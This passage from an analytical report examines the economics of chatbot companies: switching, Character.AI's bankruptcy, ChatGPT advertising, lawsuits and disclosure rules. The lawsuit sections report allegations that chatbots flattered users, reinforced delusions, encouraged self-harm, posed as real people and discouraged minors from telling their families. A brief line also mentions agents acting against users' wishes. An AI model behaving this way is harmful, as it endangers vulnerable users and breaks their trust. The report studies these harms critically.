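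Claude kept its gains. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) puts its share of daily users among the top seven chatbot apps at roughly 4 percent in February and 10 percent in March. PPC Land reported that Claude's share of web traffic was still growing in late May, at 8.9 percent, up from 6 percent a month earlier. If most of the newcomers had gone back to ChatGPT after a few weeks, Claude would have needed many other new users to replace them.

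But these totals are aggregate, so we cannot use them to tell how many boycotters stayed away or to separate the boycott's effect from other causes. ChatGPT's share of daily users had already been falling for three months, and OpenAI had retired GPT-4o two weeks before the Pentagon deal. In March, ChatGPT's downloads rose 8 percent.

The boycott does show that many people can leave a chatbot within days when they have a public reason and a well-known alternative. They seldom have either when the problem is flattery, because many people don't recognize it and rival chatbots flatter too.

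### Businesses

A business has more to move than an individual, but it can pay staff to do the work. OpenAI's *Migrate to Codex* describes a tool that brings a customer's setup from a rival coding agent into Codex, OpenAI's own. The tool can import written instructions, saved procedures, connections to other software and the last 30 days of sessions. OpenAI tells customers to review the result before relying on it, especially permissions, sign-ins and automatic steps that may behave differently in Codex.

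Copying the files may therefore be a small part of the cost of switching. The same instructions can produce different answers from a different model, so a careful company will test them again. Suppose an insurer has 30 automated tasks, and retesting each one takes 40 hours of staff time at $100 an hour, for a total of $120,000. If the rival's model would save $50,000 a year in fees, the insurer needs almost two and a half years to recover that cost. If the current model makes errors that cost the insurer $400,000 a year and the rival's would not, it recovers the cost in under four months. The cost of retesting does more to protect a supplier that slightly overcharges than one whose model makes expensive errors.

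When a supplier retires a model, the insurer has to retest everything even if it stays with that supplier, so moving to a rival takes little extra work. This gives suppliers a reason to keep old models available to businesses for longer, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

Large customers can also bargain. One that spends millions of dollars a year can ask for a fix before it renews its contract and keep a second supplier tested and ready in case the first refuses. A person paying $20 a month can do neither. OpenAI missed sales targets after Anthropic gained business from large companies, which suggests that suppliers have to take the threat of switching seriously.

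That pressure mostly benefits the employer. In Zou's survey, 72 percent of people with a paid plan for Microsoft's Copilot got it through work or school. An employee who finds that a workplace assistant approves every draft and grievance cannot choose another supplier. On Claude's business plans, the workspace's owner decides whether members can export their own data, so employees may not be able to take their conversations with them.

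### Whose departure would punish harmful behavior

People who use a chatbot for occasional tasks can easily switch to another. They can punish a company for false answers or absurd praise by leaving, provided they notice the problem and a rival does better. Many pay nothing, however, so the company loses less when they leave than when a subscriber does.

Years of stored conversations make it harder for subscribers to leave an AI product, but import tools are making it easier. In the fix-or-keep model, when users can leave more easily, a company is more willing to fix behaviors they dislike and less willing to fix those they came for. Import tools can have both effects, since users can take their history to a chatbot without a behavior they dislike, or to one that still offers the flattery they miss after a companion is fixed.

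Attached users may stay even if they can take their entire chat history with them. Memory of past chats changed few outcomes in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, so users' attachment may not depend mainly on stored data. The users who tried to train their own copies of GPT-4o could instead have pasted their memories into a rival chatbot in minutes. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend that companion services give people emotional as well as technical support for leaving.

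Dependent users rarely pressure a company to fix the behavior that harms them. A man whose chatbot agrees with his false belief that his sister is plotting against him doesn't want to leave, and he may cancel only if the company makes the chatbot disagree.

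## Whether dependent users are profitable: Character.AI

A user who feels unable to leave a chatbot may still be unprofitable, because the company pays for computing every time she sends a message. If she talks to it for hours a day and this costs more than she brings in, the company would gain from a fix that made her use the chatbot less. Character.AI, the service for chatting with invented characters, had millions of devoted users and went bankrupt in October 2026, partly because of its computing bills.

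### What an extra hour of use is worth

Showing a user another stored video costs a social media company very little. A chatbot's reply costs more because the model has to generate it one word or part of a word at a time, with calculations on expensive chips at every step. The model also has to process the earlier messages, so a reply late in a long conversation usually costs more than the first one. Companies can save and reuse some of this work, but longer use still costs them more.

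Whether companies earn that money back depends on how they charge. Suppose an hour of chat costs a companion app 4 cents in computing. An extra hour brings in nothing from a subscriber on a flat fee, 3 cents from advertisers, an average of 5 cents from users who can buy virtual gifts, or 6 cents from a usage charge. The table shows the company's profit on one more hour, in cents.

| How the company charges | Computing costs 4 cents | Computing costs 1 cent |
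|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | −4 | −1 |
| Advertising | −1 | +2 |
| In-app purchases | +1 | +4 |
| Usage charge | +2 | +5 |

Cheaper computing reduces the company's loss on each extra hour a subscriber spends on the app, but that hour still doesn't make a profit. If the app sells advertising, cheaper computing turns a small loss on the extra hour into a profit, which gives the company a reason to keep people talking. Average revenue from in-app purchases can be misleading because a few heavy spenders may account for most of it, as in gambling.

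Even when subscribers pay a flat fee, the company has some reason to want heavy use. If another hour of chat this month makes someone half a percentage point more likely to renew a $10 subscription, that hour brings in an average of 5 cents, which is more than it costs to provide. The most profitable subscriber would hate to lose the chatbot but seldom talks to it. A company can therefore profit by limiting how long its subscribers chat, but would lose money if it weakened their attachment.

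### Character.AI's finances

Most of what is public about Character.AI's finances comes from a court declaration by its chief executive, Colin Adams. Koebler (2026) reported on the declaration for the news site 404 Media in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) collects the main figures. The advertising figure comes from *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026).

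| | $ million a month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | 13.8 |
| Computing, 2025 | 10.0 |
| Computing, January–August 2026 | 7.0 |
| Salaries and benefits, January–August 2026 | 2.5 |
| Subscription revenue at its peak | 2.8 |
| Advertising revenue after 13 months of growth | 2.5 |
| Revenue from all sources at its peak | 5.3 |
| Loss, August 2026 | 8–9 |

Press reports commonly put Character.AI's monthly users at about 20 million. At that number, the company earned at most 27 cents per user per month in 2025 and spent 50 cents on computing. iMagazine's *Character.AI ogłasza upadłość. Miliony użytkowników nie wystarczyły, by opłacić rachunki za AI* (2026) gives 12 million users, which would raise revenue to at most 44 cents and computing to 83 cents. Either way, the company earned at most 53 cents for each dollar it spent on computing.

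That comparison is probably too harsh, because it seems to set 2026 revenue against 2025 costs. Advertising began only in mid-2025 and was still growing a year later. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) also pairs the $5.3 million with 2026 computing costs, although it reports that monthly revenue exceeded that amount. If the peak came in 2026, Character.AI earned up to 76 cents for each dollar it spent on computing. It was getting closer to covering its computing bill, but it still had to pay its staff and lawyers.

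We can't tell from these averages what a dependent user cost, because they combine people who opened the app once with people who chatted all evening. Some of the computing also went into training models, which costs the same however much people chat. If an average user cost 50 cents a month, someone who chatted 20 times as much would have cost about $10, the price of a monthly subscription. Most users didn't subscribe. At $10 a month, even the peak subscription revenue would have come from only 280,000 people, or 1.4 percent of 20 million users.

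In the fix-or-keep model, V, the yearly profit on a user the company keeps, is negative for these users. At the 2026 computing cost and peak revenue, Character.AI would have lost about $1 a year on each of them. A fix that drove away an extra 10 percent of them would then have saved about $2 million a year, which could help pay for the fix. This assumes that the people who left were average users and that computing costs fell in line with use. But a company that expects computing to become much cheaper may accept the loss for a while to keep users it hopes will pay later.

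### From a $1 billion valuation to bankruptcy

Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021, and two years later investors valued it at $1 billion. In 2024 Google rehired the founders in a $2.7 billion deal. Futurism's *Billion Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI* reports that the company then began to give up building its own models and use cheaper open ones instead, and that it had always struggled to bring in revenue.

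Character.AI introduced advertising in mid-2025. That November, while families were suing it over harm to teenagers, it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company called its steps "extraordinary" and more conservative than those of its peers. In early 2026 it added in-app purchases. Adams also cut staff and moved the service to cheaper chips. Losses shrank, but many employees left because they doubted the company would last.

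Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. By then, Disney had taken on most of its staff, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*. The company still had $59.4 million in cash, enough for about seven months at the rate it was losing money in August.

In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company attributed its troubles to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The published figures are enough to roughly separate these causes.

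Computing was the largest expense, at 45 percent of costs by Rijo's account. If computing had been free, the company would have saved about $7 million a month and still lost $1 million to $2 million.

Character.AI would have lost money even without any lawsuits, and Koebler reports that its filings acknowledge this. Computing and salaries together averaged $9.5 million a month, about $4 million more than the company earned in its best month. Legal bills were only part of its other spending, which also included marketing and totaled at most about $5 million a month. Lawsuits may have done more damage by discouraging investors. Koebler argues that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have similar cost problems but have kept raising money. The accounts don't show whether Character.AI could have done the same if no one had sued it.

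The effect of the teen ban is the hardest to isolate. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors’ accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that minors hold about 10 percent of the company's 21 million American accounts. If they had cost and earned the company as much as other users, banning them would have reduced its losses. But teenagers may have chatted more than adults or paid less, and some had probably registered as adults. The company's computing costs fell by 30 percent between 2025 and 2026, which could reflect the ban, the cheaper chips or the switch to open models. Advertising revenue kept growing after the ban, but it might have grown faster without it. The ban may also have cost the company teenagers who would have become paying adults. So neither the bankruptcy nor the falling costs show whether protecting teenagers helps or hurts a chatbot company financially.

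### The sale and users' conversations

On December 2, Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for its consumer platform with a bid of more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of the bid is cash and that the investor Octave Fund I backs the buyer. Disney won a license to some of the company's technology and other intellectual property for $20 million. The court has not yet approved either deal. Judge Brendan Shannon will hold a hearing on December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete the sales around December 31.

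The winning bid comes to about $1.60 per monthly user. A buyer who expected to make even 50 cents a month per user would expect to recover the price in a little over three months, so rivals would presumably have bid more. Bidders apparently did not expect large, dependable profits from these users. But bankrupt companies tend to sell cheaply, and anyone running this platform risks new lawsuits, so the price is a poor guide to what attached users are worth elsewhere.

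The buyer will also get adult users' conversations. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that user information will move with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but that under-18s' accounts and associated data will not transfer. The plan Hong described before the auction included minors' conversations, and attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed it because it did not restrict what the buyer could do with the data.

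Adults may have little protection. An earlier $10 million contract with the same buyer required a court order that would let chats move without users' further consent and free the buyer from liability for past conversations. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that Character.AI's promises about consent and age checks would have lapsed when the sale closed, and that the buyer made no privacy commitments. The final terms may differ. If they don't, the buyer will acquire users attached to its characters without having to pay for harm from past conversations.

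Keeping minors' accounts out of the sale also does not settle what happens to models trained on their conversations. The states asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data, and Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the judge should pause the sale until someone has established how the company built them. Character.AI acknowledges in its documentation that it trains on users' interactions, and deleting a chat does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

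Users can download their data or delete their accounts. If someone has a long relationship with a character, deleting the account keeps years of confidences from a company they never chose, but it also ends the relationship. Users who are less attached give up much less to protect their privacy.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT two months after putting its advertising plans on hold to concentrate on improving the product. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) describes the terms as of February 2026. Free users could avoid ads by buying a Plus or Pro subscription or by accepting fewer messages a day. OpenAI uses the conversation to choose which ads to show, but says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers.

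On August 31, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. With about 1.1 billion monthly users, that is roughly 8 cents per user a month, less than the 12 cents or so that Character.AI earned from advertising. Many ChatGPT users see no ads, so the figure is higher for those who do. One $20 monthly subscription brings in as much as advertising does from about 260 average users. At present, OpenAI would therefore lose more from a fix that made subscribers cancel than from one that made the same number of free users leave.

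The choice between ads and fewer messages shows that free users' time is worth more to OpenAI when they see ads. Without ads, OpenAI may recover the cost of each message only if the user eventually subscribes. Ads can help cover that cost, which gives the company less reason to limit heavy use.

Ji and colleagues built a mathematical model of how a company might combine ads and subscriptions. In the model, a single platform offers plans that differ in quality, amount of advertising and price. Higher quality can mean a more capable model, more computing per answer or a larger message allowance, and each improvement costs more than the last. Advertising makes the service less useful, because people may distrust a sponsored recommendation or hold back information. But better service makes advertising more valuable, because a chatbot that can identify what someone needs can also match ads to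 that need.

The platform doesn't know how much any particular person values quality, written θ and running from 0 to 1. If it offers a good cheap plan, people who would have paid for the expensive one may choose the cheap one instead. The model accounts for this by replacing θ with a "virtual value",

θ − (1 − F(θ)) / f(θ)

where F(θ) is the share of people whose value is below θ and f(θ) is how densely people cluster around it. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this works out to 2θ − 1, which is negative for everyone below 0.5. A platform funded only by subscriptions would then offer half of all potential users nothing useful, even though they would pay something for it.

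Advertising can make it profitable to serve some of these people, but the mid-tier plans get worse. Premium subscribers then have a less attractive alternative, so the platform can charge them more for the same ad-free service. In some settings, consumers as a group do best under a moderate limit on advertising, because a complete ban would also remove money that pays for better service.

In the model, when computing gets cheaper, the platform improves its service and shows fewer ads to people on partly ad-supported plans. If the cost falls far enough, total advertising revenue can still exceed its original level because the remaining ads are worth more. A person might therefore see fewer ads while the company depends more on advertising.

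Ji and colleagues assume that better service makes ads more valuable and that the platform has no rivals, and they leave out dependence. In their model, the company attracts people by being useful, but a real chatbot could also hold their attention by flattering them. Advertisers may pay as much to reach a flattered user as a well-advised one. If so, cheaper computing would make flattery more profitable too.

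### Do computing costs protect users?

Expensive computing can benefit dependent users. A company that loses money on every extra hour of use has a reason to cap messages, suggest breaks and avoid characters that plead with people to stay, even if nobody sues it.

This protection may not last, because the cost of using AI is falling fast. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an hour of chat that costs 4 cents to provide and earns 3 cents in advertising would cost less than it earns after about six weeks. After a year, it would cost about a third of a cent.

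Companies' computing bills fall more slowly. Character.AI's monthly computing costs only halved between 2024 and 2026, though usage also affected them. Companies can spend what they save on more capable models, longer memories and voice conversations. Many users would welcome these improvements, some of which could also make a companion harder to give up.

A company can also make money from a message cap. Someone who reaches the limit in the middle of an emotional conversation may pay to continue, and the people who most need to stop may be the most willing to pay. The limits in "Digital Addiction" helped people because users chose their own limits in advance and most couldn't immediately override them. A cap that the company sets and anyone can immediately lift for a few dollars works in almost the opposite way.

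A company that is short of cash and losing money on attached users can get them to chat less or earn more from them. Character.AI tried to earn more through advertising and in-app purchases, while cutting the cost of each conversation. The financial figures don't show whether it deliberately used people's attachment to sell to them. But a struggling company can expect attached users to be the least likely to leave if it adds ads or lets the service get worse.

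Financial trouble can discourage fixes in other ways. If a safer model costs more to run, a company trying to save money may send fewer conversations to it. A company close to bankruptcy also has less to fear from a large verdict, because it cannot pay out more than it has. The owners of a company with $60 million in assets lose no more from a $500 million judgment than from a $60 million one.

Character.AI could not afford to serve its dependent users, but a rival with cheaper models, more subscribers or higher prices could profit from similar users. PYMNTS puts companion apps' mobile revenue at $150 million for the first three months of 2026, over twelve times the total for the same months of 2023. Even at its peak monthly revenue, Character.AI would have earned only about $16 million in a quarter from all sources. Some of the other apps may be losing money too, but their customers are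 clearly willing to pay.

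## Lawsuits as a cost of leaving harm in place

Attached users seldom punish a chatbot company by leaving, and the relatives of someone it has harmed have no subscription to cancel, but both can sue. In the fix-or-keep model, the money they might win is part of P, the cost a company expects if it leaves a harmful behavior in place.

### Expected liability

*Expected liability* is the amount a company will pay, on average, in lawsuits over a behavior. A simple estimate is the number of lawsuits times the chance of losing each one times the average award, plus legal fees.

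In the case of the companion chatbot whose users come for its flattery and are free to leave, the maker will fix the flattery only if P exceeds $8 million a year. Suppose the flattery seriously injures 50 people a year and ten of them, or their families, sue. If each has a 30 percent chance of winning and the average award is $3 million, the company expects to pay $9 million in awards. Legal fees of $100,000 a case bring the total to $10 million, so fixing the flattery is more profitable. If only five people sue, the expected total falls to $5 million and keeping the flattery is more profitable.

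Even ten lawsuits costing $10 million in total may not be enough to justify a fix, because a fix rarely prevents every injury. If it prevents 70 percent of them, it saves $7 million. Courts are also slow, and at a discount rate of 10 percent, $10 million due in five years is worth about $6.2 million today.

If $3 million is a fair value for each injury, the flattery does $150 million of harm a year, yet the company expects to pay only $9 million in awards, because most injured people never sue and most who do lose. Dependence probably widens this gap. A user who still believes a delusion the chatbot encouraged has no wish to sue. Lawsuits are more likely to come from bereaved families and users who have recovered.

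### What a plaintiff has to prove

Under *strict product liability*, a seller is responsible for injuries from a defective product even if the seller was careful. The plaintiff must show that what the seller supplied is a product, that it was defective and that the defect caused the injury. In a negligence claim, the plaintiff must instead show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the injury.

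Product liability law developed around physical objects and doesn't fit chatbots well. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida reviewed the problem in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the first ruling in the cases families have brought against Character.AI. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products, including those in video games and Dungeons & Dragons books. But a Florida court treated the Lyft app as a product when a plaintiff claimed its design had distracted a driver.

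Plaintiffs therefore focus on design. A missing age check is clearly a design choice, but flattery consists of words, so a company can call it content. Plaintiffs can answer that the company produced the flattery by choosing what to reward in training. OpenAI's own account of how its thumbs-up signal contributed to the April 2025 update would support that argument.

Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, may help chatbot companies less than it helped social media companies, because a chatbot's answers come from the company's own system. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected the Section 230 defense for chatbots.

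Causation is harder to prove. Suppose 10 in every million users would have a mental health crisis in a given year without the flattery, and 15 would with it. The flattery causes five of the 15 crises, but nobody can tell from the statistics which five. A civil plaintiff has to show that the flattery more likely than not caused their crisis, and for each of the 15 the chance is one in three. On this evidence alone, all 15 would lose. Statistics alone would be enough only if the flattery more than doubled the risk.

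Plaintiffs need evidence about the particular person, and chat records provide a great deal of it. The records show what the chatbot wrote, but not what the person would have done without those messages. Under Florida law, plaintiffs who sue over a missing warning lose that claim if they ignored the warnings they did get or already knew the danger.

When a user hurts someone else, a company can also argue that it could not have foreseen the act. A woman suing OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

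### The Garcia ruling and the settlements

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become addicted to the app and fallen in love with one of its characters. A therapist who didn't know he used Character.AI had diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media.

In May 2025, Conway allowed all but one of Garcia's claims to proceed. At that stage a judge has to assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Conway did not decide whether the chatbot caused the death.

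| Claim | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | Allowed | The app is a product where the claim concerns its design, not its ideas or expressions |
| Negligence | Allowed | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control |
| Breach of a state law on sexual conduct toward minors online | Allowed | The two sides had barely argued whether the chats broke it |
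| Failure to warn | Allowed | Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app had she known the danger |
| Deceptive practices | Allowed | Characters allegedly insisted they were real people |
| Unjust enrichment | Allowed | It was too early to say that access to the app was fair payment for the boy's data |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | The alleged conduct was not outrageous enough and was not directed at Garcia |

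The design features at issue included characters' human mannerisms, such as stuttering, and the lack of age checks, reporting tools and a way to block indecent content.

Conway agreed that Character.AI could defend its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage", because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Goldman responds that speech is words strung together. He also argues that design can't be separated from expression, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. This second argument matters more for flattery than for age checks. If higher courts accept it, companies could defend a sycophantic chatbot as protected expression.

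Garcia's case settled before a higher court could review it. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle with several families (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News, which could not obtain the terms. *The Listener’s First Amendment* notes that no appellate court has reviewed Conway's ruling on speech.

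Settlements can compensate families years sooner than a trial, but nobody learns whether a jury would have blamed the chatbot.

### Family lawsuits against OpenAI

In February 2026, a San Francisco court began coordinating 12 lawsuits over ChatGPT. The plaintiffs' motion described eight of them, and five of those eight concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The National Law Review reports that the plaintiffs allege ChatGPT's "sycophantic design" reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI released ChatGPT without adequate testing.

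Coordination lets plaintiffs share evidence and pretrial costs. That makes suing cheaper and so probably raises the number of people who do.

In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits that it expected to join the existing group of cases. Two are from users, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis from which they are now recovering. In the third, a Lebanese father, Charbel Habib, alleges that ChatGPT drew his 15-year-old son into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. The boy died by suicide in April 2026.

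Tech Justice Law says the coordinated litigation is about GPT-4o. But OpenAI removed that model from ChatGPT in February, and Habib's complaint describes suicidal conversations in late March. If his allegations are true, retiring GPT-4o did not remove the danger.

By December 1, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 coordinated cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service remained a central question. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would exempt it from strict product liability. The negligence claims could continue even if OpenAI wins that argument.

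A federal case shows how people who never used a chatbot can make its behavior costly for the company that runs it. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A state lawsuit concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and a federal one concerns whether it contributed to his. The Daily Journal (2026) reported that in April a federal judge refused to pause the federal case while the state case went ahead.

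If each of the 33 plaintiffs won $6 million, the amount a Los Angeles jury awarded one social media user in March, OpenAI would owe $198 million, about a fifth of ChatGPT's annual ad revenue. Awards for a death could be much larger, and more people may sue. The Free Speech Center cites a tracker that lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. OpenAI can also win, as it did in May 2025 against a radio host who sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely described him as an embezzler.

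### State lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleges that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide, and wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Stan reports that the penalties could run into billions of dollars.

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI through the same outside lawyers. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main accusation as being that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. The states cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates people to increase engagement and build dependency. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged minors to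 disclose personal information and sometimes discouraged them from telling their families, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*. The states have yet to prove these allegations, and OpenAI says it has safeguards and continues to strengthen them.

In a consumer-protection lawsuit, a state that shows a company misled the public about safety may not have to prove that an AI's flattery caused any one person's crisis. Penalties can grow with the number of violations, as in New Mexico's case against Meta, where the penalty was $5,000 per violation. The total can therefore reflect how many people were exposed to a behavior, even if few of them would ever sue.

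A company can reduce its risk of deception claims by promising less. If OpenAI stopped calling ChatGPT safe and trustworthy, future deception claims would be weaker, but the chatbot would still treat users the same way. Claims about defective design give a company a stronger reason to change the model.

Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, and previously redacted details became public in October. The state alleges that in 2025 the company's chatbots encouraged users, some of them children, to starve or injure themselves. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes a March 2025 email, included in the complaint, in which a user reported a chatbot's abuse to the company's help center. If the email is genuine, the company had at least one direct warning. Oberoi could not reproduce the behavior on the current service, but a journalist's brief test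 could easily miss behavior that appears only in some conversations.

### Companies that cannot pay

A company can lose only what it has, so a large damages award does little to deter one with few assets. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company is "judgment-proof" when its assets are too small to cover the harm it may cause. Such a company spends too little on safety and has little reason to buy liability insurance, which would mostly protect the people it injures.

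Suppose a fix costs $3 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $500 million judgment from 2 percent to 1 percent. A company that could pay the full judgment saves an expected $5 million a year, so it makes the fix. A company with $60 million in assets can lose at most that amount, so it saves an expected $600,000 a year and leaves the harmful behavior in place.

The company's choice also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company with $200 million in assets would save only $2 million by making the fix, so it would refuse. Under negligence, if the fix counts as reasonable care, a company that makes it owes nothing even if someone is hurt. The company then saves the whole 2 percent risk, worth $4 million, so it makes the fix. Shavell showed that negligence can in this way keep some companies careful even though their assets are smaller than the harm. The company with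 $60 million would save just $1.2 million and still refuse.

Character.AI had about $59 million in cash when it filed for bankruptcy, so it resembles the smallest of these companies. Plaintiffs can get around the problem by also suing a richer partner. Conway let Garcia pursue Google on two theories, that it supplied a component of the app and that it knowingly assisted Character.AI's wrongdoing. Both rested on allegations that Google contributed the underlying technology and essential computing. A partner that may have to pay damages has a reason to insist on fixes before it invests. Goldman worries that developers might stop letting other companies build on their models if they could be held liable for every injury.

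Florida's attempt to reach Altman personally is another way around a company's limited assets, although OpenAI has far more money than Character.AI had.

### Whether studying harm creates legal risk

The case against Google also suggests why a cautious lawyer might prefer that a company not study harm. To show that Google knowingly assisted wrongdoing, Garcia needed evidence of actual knowledge, not just proof that Google should have known. Conway held that Google employees' research into the dangers of its models could support an inference that it knew. Without that research, this claim would have been weaker. Goldman points out that Conway could not yet consider whether Google or Character.AI had later dealt with the employees' concerns. A company that finds and fixes a problem may therefore still have its research used against it in court.

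The eight states similarly use OpenAI's admissions about a recent incident against it, in claims about AI agents that act against users' wishes.

A company that doesn't know about a harm can still be liable for it, because strict liability does not require knowledge and negligence covers dangers the company should have foreseen. The family plaintiffs and the states both accuse OpenAI of testing too little. Research that leads to a prompt fix can therefore reduce liability by preventing injuries and showing reasonable care, while a company takes the greatest legal risk if it documents a harm and leaves it in place.

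Evidence about what companies do is mixed. In 2025, current and former Meta employees told Congress that after the 2021 leaks, company lawyers had screened and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research. In October 2025, when families were already suing OpenAI, the company published its estimate of how many users show emotional attachment. It had not studied such attachment before late 2024, but that gap began before the lawsuits. Published studies are a biased sample, because outsiders rarely hear about research that a company cancels or never starts.

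### Changes before and after lawsuits

If lawsuits cause fixes, more of them should follow lawsuits than precede them. The record at Character.AI and OpenAI includes both.

| Change | Date | Relation to lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI's app loses its rating as suitable for ages 12 and up | About August 2024 | Two months before Garcia sued |
| Character.AI announces suicide prevention resources | October 2024 | The day Garcia sued |
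| OpenAI withdraws the flattering HH update | April 2025 | Four months before the first family sued it |
| OpenAI introduces GPT-5, which validates users less | August 2025 | Weeks before the first family sued it |
| OpenAI describes retraining its model with clinicians' help | October 2025 | After the first family sued it |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chats for minors | November 2025 | While several families were suing |

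Litigation probably had little to do with OpenAI's withdrawal of the HH update, because public ridicule began at once and the company reversed it within days. The other early changes are harder to interpret, because a fix made before a lawsuit may still be a response to the risk of one. By August 2024, six months had passed since Sewell Setzer's death. Character.AI also made its deal with Google that month, which could have prompted a review of the app.

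Character.AI must have been preparing the prevention resources mentioned in WUFT (2025) before the day Garcia sued. The company may have known the lawsuit was coming, or it may have moved up an announcement it had already planned. The date suggests that the lawsuit affected when the company announced the resources, but not that it caused the company to develop them.

When a company fixes a harm after a lawsuit, it is hard to tell whether the lawsuit caused the fix. The death that leads a family to sue also brings press coverage, political pressure and concern among staff, any of which could produce the same change. And if Kentucky's allegations are accurate, Character.AI's chatbots were still encouraging self-harm months after Garcia sued.

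The link between a lawsuit and a fix is clearest when the settlement specifies the fix, as with Meta's two-hour limit for teenagers. After settling, Character.AI and the families' lawyers said they would keep working together on youth safety, but outsiders can't tell whether the settlement required the company to change anything.

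## What disclosure can change

Lawsuits can reveal a company's internal documents, but only after the harm has happened. A *disclosure* rule makes a company reveal information earlier. The company may have to show its users warnings, reminders that a chatbot is not human, or a count of the hours they have spent with it. It may have to publish how often its product harms people or makes them dependent. Or it may have to give regulators and auditors access to experiments and data that the public never sees.

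### How information changes the company's choice

The fix-or-keep model includes a companion chatbot whose million users come for its flattery and are free to leave. The chatbot's maker will remove the flattery only if the company expects keeping it to cost more than $8 million a year.

Suppose the company has to warn users that the chatbot often agrees with them when they are wrong. With the warning, another 2 percent of users leave if the flattery stays, while the share who leave after a fix falls by 1 percentage point because users understand the reason for the change. Each percentage point is worth $600,000, so the threshold falls from $8 million to $6.2 million. This depends on users reacting to the warning, and the most dependent users are probably the least likely to react.

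Published figures also reach people who have not joined yet. If a high rate of harm deters 20,000 of them and a fix would persuade them to join, the company would gain another $1.2 million a year by making it. But a percentage can also reassure people by making the number affected seem negligible. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 percent of weekly users show heightened attachment amounts to 1.2 million people.

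A regulator that sees the company's experiments can raise the expected cost of keeping the flattery. If the evidence increases the yearly chance of a $50 million penalty from 2 to 12 percent, the expected cost rises by $5 million a year. This can work even if dependent users do nothing, but the regulator must be able and willing to impose the penalty.

### Whether warnings and reminders work

TikTok's 60-minute prompt for teenagers cut average use by only about 1.5 minutes a day, or 1.4 percent, in the company's test. A few teenagers could have cut back much more, since the average would fall by the same amount if one in 40 used the app for an hour less and the other 39 ignored the prompt. The average doesn't show whether the heaviest users cut back.

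The time limits in "Digital Addiction" reduced use by 22 minutes a day, almost 15 times as much as TikTok's prompt did. The two results are not directly comparable, because the limits covered several apps and the participants were adult volunteers. But the difference in design probably matters too, since TikTok's prompt interrupted teenagers who were already absorbed in the app and could dismiss it, while participants in the experiment had committed to limits in advance.

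Telling people how much they use a product may not help much either, since the experiment's control group still underestimated its future use after such reminders. Messages that point gamblers to protective tools may also have little effect, because few gamblers use the tools.

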